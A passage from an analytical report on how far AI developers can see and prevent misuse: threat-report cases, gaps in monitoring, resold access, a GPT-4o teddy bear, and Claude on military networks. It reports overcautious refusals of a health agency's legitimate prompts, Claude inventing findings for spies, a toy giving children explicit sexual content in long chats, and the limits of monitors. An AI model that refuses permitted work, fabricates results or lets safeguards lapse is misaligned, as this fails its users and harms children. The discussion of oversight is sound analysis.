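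OpenAI's cases more often involve fraud and propaganda. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists eight case studies: three on scams, one on what the company calls virtual targeting, and four on covert influence. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. The operators had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, from which OpenAI learned how they were trying to stay hidden. Anthropic mentions that Google's contribution includes a tracker of attempts to copy models through their answers.

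Attackers may also divide their work between developers. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. The dating apps used Claude to hold the conversations and other companies' models to produce the pictures and suggest short replies. No developer could see the whole scheme from its own traffic, and Anthropic passed its findings to the others.

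### The cases nobody found

None of these numbers measures how much misuse the developers miss. Anthropic's 43 cases could be most of the serious operations on its platform or one in a hundred. The company chose them because they were notable and novel, and it warns that they are not typical. A higher count next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

The cases that developers catch also differ from those they miss. The 2025 spies ran a fast and sustained campaign, and a more patient group sending a few requests a day might have escaped detection. The two outside tips suggest that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed at least two of the nine influence operations.

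A developer could estimate how much misuse its monitoring misses. Its staff could run mock campaigns and count how many are caught, although this would test only the methods they had thought of. The developer could also compare its findings with a list that outsiders had compiled independently. If researchers identified 20 operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already caught five of them, its monitoring would appear to catch about a quarter of such operations. The true share would be lower if both tended to find the same conspicuous operations. Anthropic gives no estimate of this kind in either report, so a regulator could not tell from them how well the company was meeting a duty to monitor.

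### Resold access and open models

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks that developers are much less likely to detect. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes software, often adapted from tools for testing an organisation's own defences, that lets AI agents carry out attacks. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed their speed and low cost largely to this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

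Open models are good enough to help attackers, and their developers can't see how they are used. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weights model released in January 2026. The model performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker banned from Claude at that point would therefore have lost some ability, but by no means all of it.

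A ban may also come too late to matter. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help the consultant got from Claude but did not stop the platform.

Resold access passes through the developer's servers, but it makes it harder to tell who is using an account. Anthropic found one reseller's account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Their requests would look incoherent to anyone who assumed they came from a single customer. When a thief uses a stolen API key, the requests appear under an honest company's name, mixed in with its real traffic. A duty on customers to protect their keys would help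 here, since many thieves find keys that companies have carelessly left in public code or apps.

Bans on resellers often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but its operator was back within days. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, and can require proof of identity for suspicious accounts.

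The NCSC's advice is mostly for potential victims. The attackers it had observed exploited only known weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Defenders who monitor their systems can also detect the attack software, though the agency warns that later versions may be harder to spot. On Calabresi's test, the cheapest way to stop many of these break-ins is therefore for the target to fix a known weakness. That does not excuse a developer that can see 30 break-ins under way, but the target's own security matters more as attackers move to models that nobody monitors.

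### How far outsiders can check the reports

After the September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The complaint is fair for the biology cases, where Anthropic withholds the countries, the institutions and most of the research details, saying that the scientists may have meant no harm and that naming them could put them at risk. The complaint also applies to the 2025 espionage report, in which Anthropic names no victims, lists none of the attackers' servers and offers no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

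Outsiders can check more about the other cases. For many of them, Anthropic lists web domains and social media accounts, and it links to a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that it says matches Claude's text word for word. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the Central African operation. Journalists at Forbidden Stories described the surveillance company's product in 2023, three years before Anthropic found a similar one being built with Claude. This evidence is stronger for the existence of the operations than for Anthropic's account of what Claude did in them, because only Anthropic has the logs.

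Anthropic sells AI, so it also benefits from stories about powerful models and watchful staff, but both reports include unflattering admissions. Claude invented findings during the espionage campaign, and in one of the Chinese surveillance cases it complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic exaggerated the whole story, but they don't make its estimates more precise. An auditor with the logs could count the requests the spies sent and the organisations they named. To check the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, the auditor would also need to know what the spies did without Claude.

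## A children's toy built on GPT-4o: usage policies and sign-up checks

The spies who used Claude had good reason to hide what they were doing, but the toymaker FoloToy sold its product openly. In 2025 the Singapore company sold Kumma, a teddy bear with a microphone and speaker zipped inside, on its website for $99. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. FoloToy was the integrator and the child was the user, with no bank or hospital in between to supervise.

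*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published 40 reports on dangerous toys, bought a Kumma toy and talked to it.

### An hour with the bear

PIRG bought four AI toys with a combined list price of $494. One could not stay connected to the internet, so the researchers fully tested only three. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

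When it ran on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. In longer ones, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up some the researchers had not mentioned, including role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

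Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The toys also answer differently each time, so the results are only a sample and cannot show how often Kumma would fail with real children. But the researchers made it fail just by being patient, without any technical tricks.

Press coverage often blamed OpenAI's model for more than it did. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentions advice on lighting matches among the complaints that preceded OpenAI's action against FoloToy. According to PIRG's report, FoloToy's Kumma bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running a model from Mistral, a French developer. Kumma's owners could switch between different developers' models through a web interface, and no developer would have seen what the bear said on another's model.

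The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, refused most dangerous questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's fine print names OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data. If the rocket ran on an OpenAI model, as PIRG suspects, Curio's own safeguards probably explain much of the difference. Miko 3, a small robot, usually did not retain the previous question. This made it less engaging but gave conversations little chance to drift, and a toymaker can limit a toy's memory in this way without seeing inside the model.

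### A suspension and a change of model

OpenAI acted within about a week of the report. "We suspended this developer for violating our policies," the company said, according to OPB. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that his company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). But soon afterwards FoloToy's website was offering the bear at the same price, with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

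Switching models was easy for the company because its bear already offered a choice of them. The suspension ended OpenAI's involvement in the toy and any chance OpenAI had of monitoring it, but could not take Kumma off the market.

By the following spring FoloToy claimed to offer GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore considers several explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have lied, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weights models. Using an open-weights model would also make the advertisement false, because OpenAI never published GPT-5.1's weights. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller or hosting company, in which case OpenAI could truthfully say that it had cut FoloToy off.

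OpenAI could investigate this for about the price of one Kumma teddy bear. An employee could buy the toy, say an unusual sentence to it, and have software search for that sentence in the requests reaching OpenAI's servers. A match would identify the account behind the toy, but finding no match would prove less, since the request might have gone to a hosting company's servers instead. Landymore complains that OpenAI has not given a meaningful explanation.

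In a new test that PIRG published in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy may have added a better filter, or the bear may have been running a better model. Parents would want to know which, because if the model made the difference, switching models again could undo the improvement.

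### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI already knew about the general weakness that PIRG encountered. In August 2025, three months before the toy report, it said publicly that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. FoloToy could have read that statement. A talking toy is meant to keep a conversation going, so both companies had reason to expect its safeguards to weaken.

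OpenAI also knew that toymakers wanted its models, because earlier in 2025 it had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. Its usage policy had a rule about protecting minors in products built by other companies. A talking toy for children was therefore a foreseeable use in the ordinary sense, even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of Kumma.

Finding particular toys would have taken a few hours of web searching. One of the four that PIRG bought was sold as "ChatGPT-powered", and Curio named OpenAI in its privacy policy. But such a search would miss companies that don't disclose their supplier, and PIRG could not determine exactly which models Curio and Miko used. When a toy's maker hides the model's name, a parent who discovers a fault does not know which developer to tell, so the developer is less likely to hear about it. It was easier to hold OpenAI to account for Kumma because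 the toy's model was disclosed.

OpenAI could also find them by reading the system prompts sent through its API. Nobody outside the two companies appears to know what Kumma's system prompt said. But if a toymaker's prompt told the model to play a cheerful teddy bear, use short words and talk to a child of about five, a program could recognise the product from the prompt alone. A toy may send the same prompt with every request, so the program might need to read it only once per product, which would be cheaper even than Clio's twentieth of a cent per conversation.

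Other prompts would reveal less. One that described only the bear's name and cheerful personality could belong to a toy, a cartoon studio or a novelty app for adults. A prompt for a student's class project would look like one for a product on sale. The prompt could also state a false age. When campaigners examined more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in 2026, they found that many listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. A toymaker willing to give a false age in a public listing might well give one in a prompt.

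An automated classifier that checked only Kumma's answers could pass most of what it said about sex, because much of it, including the advice on trust and consent, would be unremarkable in a conversation between an adult and a chatbot. Only the system prompt would show that the speaker was a teddy bear. The researchers' questions would not have revealed that the product was for children, because the researchers sounded like adults. The role-play involving parents and children should have been easier to catch, since OpenAI prohibits sexualising minors in any product.

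OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity on its services for violations. It is not public whether its systems had flagged FoloToy before PIRG's report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the monitoring missed the bear or nobody followed up an alert. There may also have been little to find. If no child had led Kumma into such a conversation, the traffic would have contained no explicit answers until PIRG's researchers prompted some. A tester can find the fault before the toy is sold, but monitoring can catch a bad answer only after the model has produced it, and by then someone has heard it unless a filter blocked it.

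Monitoring toys also means reading what small children say. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, wants AI developers to take more responsibility for them. In Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, she also warns parents that the toys are recording devices and that a child's conversations probably reach the AI company. Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer that kept more conversations to protect children would worsen the privacy problem. Buying and testing the toy avoids this because it involves only the tester's conversations.

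### What a usage policy does

A usage policy usually combines prohibitions with conditions. OpenAI prohibits using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. Companies may build products for children with its models, but they must "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to unsuitable sexual, violent or self-harm content. Google's simpler rule bars developers from using its AI in products intended for minors, according to Landymore.

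Google can enforce its rule by finding out whom a product is for, which is usually printed on the packaging. Enforcing OpenAI's condition requires knowing much more, because someone has to find out how the toy behaves over an hour of conversation.

But a simple rule can go unenforced too. PIRG found at least five toys online that claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Google had even published a case study about Miko as a customer. To Murray and colleagues, the case study seems to imply that Gemini helped provide the guardrails for Miko's products. Using a model to screen a toy's conversation is safer than using it as the toy's voice, and Google may treat the two differently. Still, Google would find it hard to argue that it didn't know its models were going into toys.

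A usage policy is also evidence of what the developer expected. A company that writes a rule about minors has considered that minors may use its customers' products. The rule weakens any later argument that nobody could have foreseen a toy bear built on the company's model, though it does not prove that the company knew about a particular one.

The policy also shifts responsibility to the integrator. OpenAI has said that companies building on its models are responsible for protecting minors. When Kumma failed, OpenAI could therefore treat the failure as FoloToy's breach, whether or not OpenAI had ever examined the bear.

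A good argument for this division is that FoloToy knew what it was selling and could test the bear in conversations of any length. Black-box access was enough to find the fault, since PIRG had nothing more. FoloToy could also have cut conversations short, filtered the answers or chosen another model. On Calabresi's test, FoloToy was probably the cheapest cost avoider for this toy, although only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o so that its safeguards lasted longer.

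The argument assumes that the integrator is competent and willing, which a contract can't guarantee. Unlike some of its competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails, and Kumma had no setting for the child's age. OpenAI offers its customers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use them, or whether they did. OpenAI could require these tools for children's products and, if they run on its own servers, check its records to see whether a customer was using them.

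The arrangement looks stranger given the developers' age limits for their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it allows several makers of children's toys to build on them. Perhaps OpenAI regards the toymaker as the user and the child as the toymaker's customer, but for safety purposes, a five-year-old talking to a toy bear is using the model.

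A developer could still defend having different rules, because an open-ended chatbot is a poor product for a small child, while a toy with a narrow range of topics and a strict filter might be a decent one. But this defence depends on someone checking that the filter works. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG has asked companies to let outside researchers test toys before release. The developer could then use the test reports to check the filters without testing every toy itself.

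### Fifteen minutes to a simulated bear

In March 2026, PIRG reported on how much developers ask before selling access to a model, based on its researchers' experience signing up as customers. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was meant for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* gives the same account but leaves Meta out of the list.

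PIRG then used three of the platforms, which NBC News identifies as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Anthropic, the only company that had asked about minors, therefore also let the researchers build the bear. Neither account gives PIRG's answers to Anthropic's questions. If the researchers said they were making a toy for children, Anthropic had actual knowledge of the plan and let them go ahead. If they said they were not, the test shows only that a customer can gain access by lying.

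Cross told Landymore that if she were an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they planned to make a product for children. Compiling it would take almost no effort. The developer could use the list to send toymakers its findings about long conversations, apply stricter filters to their accounts and ask for test results before a toy went on sale. The developer would also know whom to contact when it found a new fault.

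An honest toymaker would have little reason to hide its business, which it advertises anyway, unless a truthful answer meant losing access. A company that wanted to put Gemini in a toy would have to lie to Google or find another supplier, whereas OpenAI's rules allow it to disclose the toy. A developer that bans children's products may therefore learn less about those built on its models than one that permits them under conditions, unless it searches for them itself.

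The sign-up test is limited because PIRG built prototypes and sold nothing. A developer might sensibly let anyone experiment for 15 minutes and save its checks for customers with substantial traffic. OpenAI's reply to PIRG concerned this later stage. The company said that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those it finds breaking them, and that it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services are not used to harm minors. PIRG could have tested that reply by running its simulated bear for a few weeks, with a prompt describing a small child and the kind of conversation that Kumma had failed, and recording whether any of the three companies objected.

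Sign-up checks would also do little to keep out a suspended toymaker, which might return under another name if it needed only an email address and a payment card. Verifying a business's identity would make that harder. For FoloToy, this would matter more than a question about its plans, since OpenAI already knew what FoloToy made. Some proposals would make identity verification compulsory.

### Who pays

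Contracts between companies can also limit how much a developer loses when a customer's product does harm. A liability cap sets the most one party can recover from the other, which in software contracts is often the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses if an outsider sues that party.

Suppose a toymaker pays a developer $20,000 a year for API access. A child follows a toy's advice on matches and starts a fire that does $500,000 of damage. The family sues the toymaker and wins. The toymaker believes the model was at fault and tries to recover the money from the developer. If the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the toymaker can recover at most $20,000, even if it proves its case.

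The family never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit what it can claim from the developer directly. If the toymaker agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from its product, the developer can pass the family's claim on to the toymaker. But this protects the developer only up to what the toymaker can pay. A small company on another continent may have no insurance and few assets, leaving the developer to pay the rest.

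A developer with such terms has less financial reason to find out what its customers are building, since the customers will bear most of their own losses. The exception is a customer that could not pay, so a developer relying on indemnities would want to know whether a toymaker was insured. It would not learn this from the sign-up processes that asked only for an email address and a card. An insurer would probably want to know how the toy had performed in tests before covering it, so requiring insurance could produce some of the safety information that the developer lacks.

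Liability caps and indemnities determine which company pays after an injury, but not whether the developer owed the child a duty of care. That depends on each country's law.

### Shops and state legislatures

A year after the first Kumma test, other toys were still failing in similar ways. In PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters again became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny had also failed in 2025, and Alilo then promised a rigorous review. In November 2026, NBC reporters found that a plush cat advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three described massacres and sexual violence (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores.

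A retailer knows the toy's name, its maker and the recommended age on the listing, which a model developer has to guess. It can also order the toy to test it, and can stop selling it whichever model it uses. OpenAI could not stop sales when Kumma moved to Coze.

After more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling these toys, Amazon removed products from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay. Amazon says brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay complains that a few toys have slipped through and that the approval process is unclear. Amazon also removed Miko's toys, although Miko says PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent guardrails. Removing whole brands is quick, but it gives a toymaker little reward for testing its product well.

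For four years from January 2027, California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16. New York's five-year ban starts in February and covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under. A regulator can enforce either ban by checking the toy and its intended age group, without establishing which model it uses or what the model's developer knew. A bedtime-story app built on the same model would presumably fall outside both bans because it is not a toy, and its safety would still depend on the app's maker and the developer's usage policy.

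## Claude on military networks: when another company runs the model

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the toymaker's requests went to OpenAI's own servers. Anthropic can't suspend the American military's use of Claude on a classified network in the same way, because other organisations run the model there. Court papers from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon describe in some detail what a developer can see when others run its model.

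### The route to the classified network

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for the military, was the main channel. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

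Palantir was therefore both the hosting company and the integrator, and the military was the deployer. People at Palantir told Albergotti that a language model usually makes up 10 to 20% of a custom Palantir application. Someone who read every request to Claude would still miss most of what such an application did.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after deployment it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Any logs therefore stay with the Pentagon and its contractors, and it is unclear which of them, if any, reviews the scores.

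The companies running the platforms had agreed to a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

### From Caracas to the courts

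In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in an operation that included bombing sites in Caracas. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation itself, not only to prepare for it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. Albergotti says officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, but thinks it played no meaningful part.

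Accounts of what happened next conflict. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. In Albergotti's account, the subject came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive was alarmed enough to tell the Pentagon. Anthropic called that account false. It said it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

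These versions may differ less than they seem to, since a question about Claude's performance that was meant as routine and technical could be heard as an objection. The court papers do not establish what the question was about. But no one disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. If someone at Anthropic did ask, it was most likely because the company had no way to look up the answer.

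The argument over limits began before the raid, in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

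Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. In law, that term means the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive government system. The Pentagon argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

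Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.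 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The two courts disagree about the designations. In California, part of the government's factual case was that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, but by August the government had backed away from that claim.

### What Anthropic said it could see

Over five months, Anthropic and people familiar with its position gave different impressions of how much it knew about military use. The April statement in the table comes from Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Washington court. The June statement comes from a Bloomberg interview about the war in Iran, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

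| 2026 | Speaker | Statement | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A source quoted by Axios | Anthropic is confident that the military has complied with its usage policy in all cases | Military use in general |
| February | Anthropic's spokesperson, quoted by Axios | "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance" | Private and government customers |
| April | Lawyers for Anthropic | No access to the model, no visibility into its use and no means of disabling or altering it | Claude on classified Pentagon systems |
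| June | Amodei, quoted by The Next Web | "we don't know exactly how these models were used" | The strike on a school in Iran |

The February source did not claim that Anthropic could read the military's requests. But it is hard to be confident about every case without knowing something about the cases.

The speakers may have had different systems in mind. The April brief describes classified networks. The government also used Claude for unclassified work, and some civilian agencies used the ordinary commercial model. However, the February source was answering questions about a military raid and made no exception for classified work.

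A better explanation is that they meant different kinds of knowledge. Elsewhere in the brief, the lawyers wrote that Anthropic lacks "direct visibility", which does not rule out indirect knowledge. The company knew the contract terms and talked regularly with Palantir. Amodei could also list the general types of work Claude did for the military, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. From this, Anthropic could be confident about how Claude was being used without observing it directly.

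Anthropic's interests had also changed. In February, journalists were asking whether Claude had assisted in a deadly raid, so the company benefited from appearing sure that its customers followed its rules. By April, the government was calling Anthropic a potential saboteur, and being unable to see the model at all helped its defense. The April account is still more reliable, because Anthropic backed it with evidence in court. The government controls the systems and had strong reason to contradict that evidence, but did not do so in California.

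### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated and concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Trump had announced the day before that the military would phase out Claude, and the phase-out period was still under way.

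US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. According to The Next Web, Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. But nobody has established that Claude had any part in the strike on the school. In June The Next Web reported that the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility for it.

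Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know what role Claude had played, but said its use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objects that a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone followed that principle.

The objection is sound, although Anthropic's rule requires so little that Amodei may well be right. His February statement describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. A strike would comply if one person with the authority to refuse it had approved it. Amodei could infer that someone had from how the American military normally fires missiles, without seeing any logs, and his "I think" suggests that he was doing so.

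To know, rather than infer, whether the strike broke a rule about Claude, Anthropic would first have to find out whether Claude had processed the target, because otherwise the strike could not have broken one. If Claude had processed it, the company would need to see what information Claude received, what Claude produced, and who then approved the strike. Those facts would be in Maven's records or the Pentagon's investigation, but Anthropic has no access to the records and no evident right to see the investigation.

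Even proof of human approval would not show that the use complied with all of Anthropic's rules. Axios's source said in February that the existing policy contained restrictions beyond the two in dispute. Anthropic had offered to drop most of them during the negotiations, but the two sides never signed the new contract. Anyone checking the strike would therefore need the full policy in force on 28 February, as well as the facts of the strike.

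The human decision may also have been hurried. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, and planners may have chosen some long in advance, so the average doesn't show how long an officer spent on the school. But it explains why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from AI, worries that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has questioned whether a list of a thousand targets contains the right ones.

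A strike could therefore comply with Anthropic's rule and still result from a poor suggestion that nobody checked properly, much as a loan officer can accept whatever the bank's assistant suggests.

### The case against supervision by a supplier

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not check its operations. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official argued that Anthropic's two prohibitions leave a considerable grey area. The official said the military could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Planners also feared coming to rely on Palantir's software and then discovering during an operation that Anthropic's terms prevented them from using it.

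The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, adds a democratic argument. It objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and says the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Albergotti compares Anthropic to the maker of a fighter jet, which may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

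This is a persuasive argument about who should command, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but have no such power over Anthropic. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the developer ignorant. The maker of a fighter jet would expect to hear about a crash that the jet's engine might have caused. The Pentagon could likewise tell Anthropic after an operation that Claude had misread an image, without giving the company any say over the next operation.

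There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted more than this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict operations in any way beyond its usage policy.

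If Michael's account is accurate, officers had good reason to dislike the idea of such a call. It would also be a poor way to inform a developer, because Anthropic would learn only about the few operations for which the Pentagon requested an exception, not about mistakes Claude made while doing permitted work.

The government also relied on how little anyone understands these models. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that its lawyers called them "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing in July. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the May hearing in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation. A customer may reasonably refuse to buy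 an unpredictable product from a company it distrusts, but if it does buy the product, the unpredictability is a reason to report failures to the company that can retrain it.

### What Anthropic could still do

Anthropic told the appeals court that it can influence how the military's models behave only before deployment. At that stage, it can still test how often Claude misidentifies an object or states a guess as a fact, and pass on the results. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the company's two limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military expertise. A developer doesn't need to know about any particular operation to say that a model is too unreliable to select targets alone.

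The Pentagon and the cloud companies then run their own tests before they approve a model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with expected results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. The testers can build more realistic cases than Anthropic can, because they know what the military wants to use the model for. But Anthropic is better able to explain a strange result, so the arrangement works only if someone reports such results to it.

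Training the model to refuse certain requests is the only safeguard that still works on a network Anthropic cannot reach. But Claude can refuse a request on the basis of its purpose only if it recognises that purpose. An application might ask it to rank buildings by importance without mentioning missiles, and a system prompt could describe a real operation as an exercise. Refusals also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts.

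That episode is also the best example of a customer's report leading to a fix, which Anthropic worked on with the agency and outside partners. A similar fault on a classified network would take longer to correct, because Anthropic cannot update a deployed model as a software company updates an app. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

Anthropic says that, apart from the dispute over limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Claude may have worked well, or customers may rarely report mistakes made in secret work, and Anthropic cannot tell which. Asking them is the obvious remedy and takes little effort, but Michael's memo listed a question Anthropic reportedly asked about an operation among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. Other developers may therefore decide that it is safer not to ask.

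A contract could make such questions routine by requiring the customer to report serious errors, keep the risk scores for a set period and let someone independent check a sample. Secrecy would make this harder but not impossible, because the Pentagon had granted Anthropic Top Secret clearances after 18 months of vetting. A few cleared employees could read a summary of failures without seeing live operations. The Pentagon would have to agree, though, and in 2026 it was demanding that its suppliers set fewer conditions.

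Anthropic's last option is to stop supplying new models. This would not switch off the copies already in use, and in February Amodei promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier. Withdrawal on these terms would protect the customer from sudden disruption but do little for anyone harmed by the existing model in the meantime.

### Ordinary cloud platforms

Anthropic also cannot see how companies use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, but unlike on the classified networks, the hosting company has a stated role in looking for abuse. Anthropic still runs Claude itself on Microsoft's platform, so knowing which cloud company bills a customer is not enough to tell who can see the requests.

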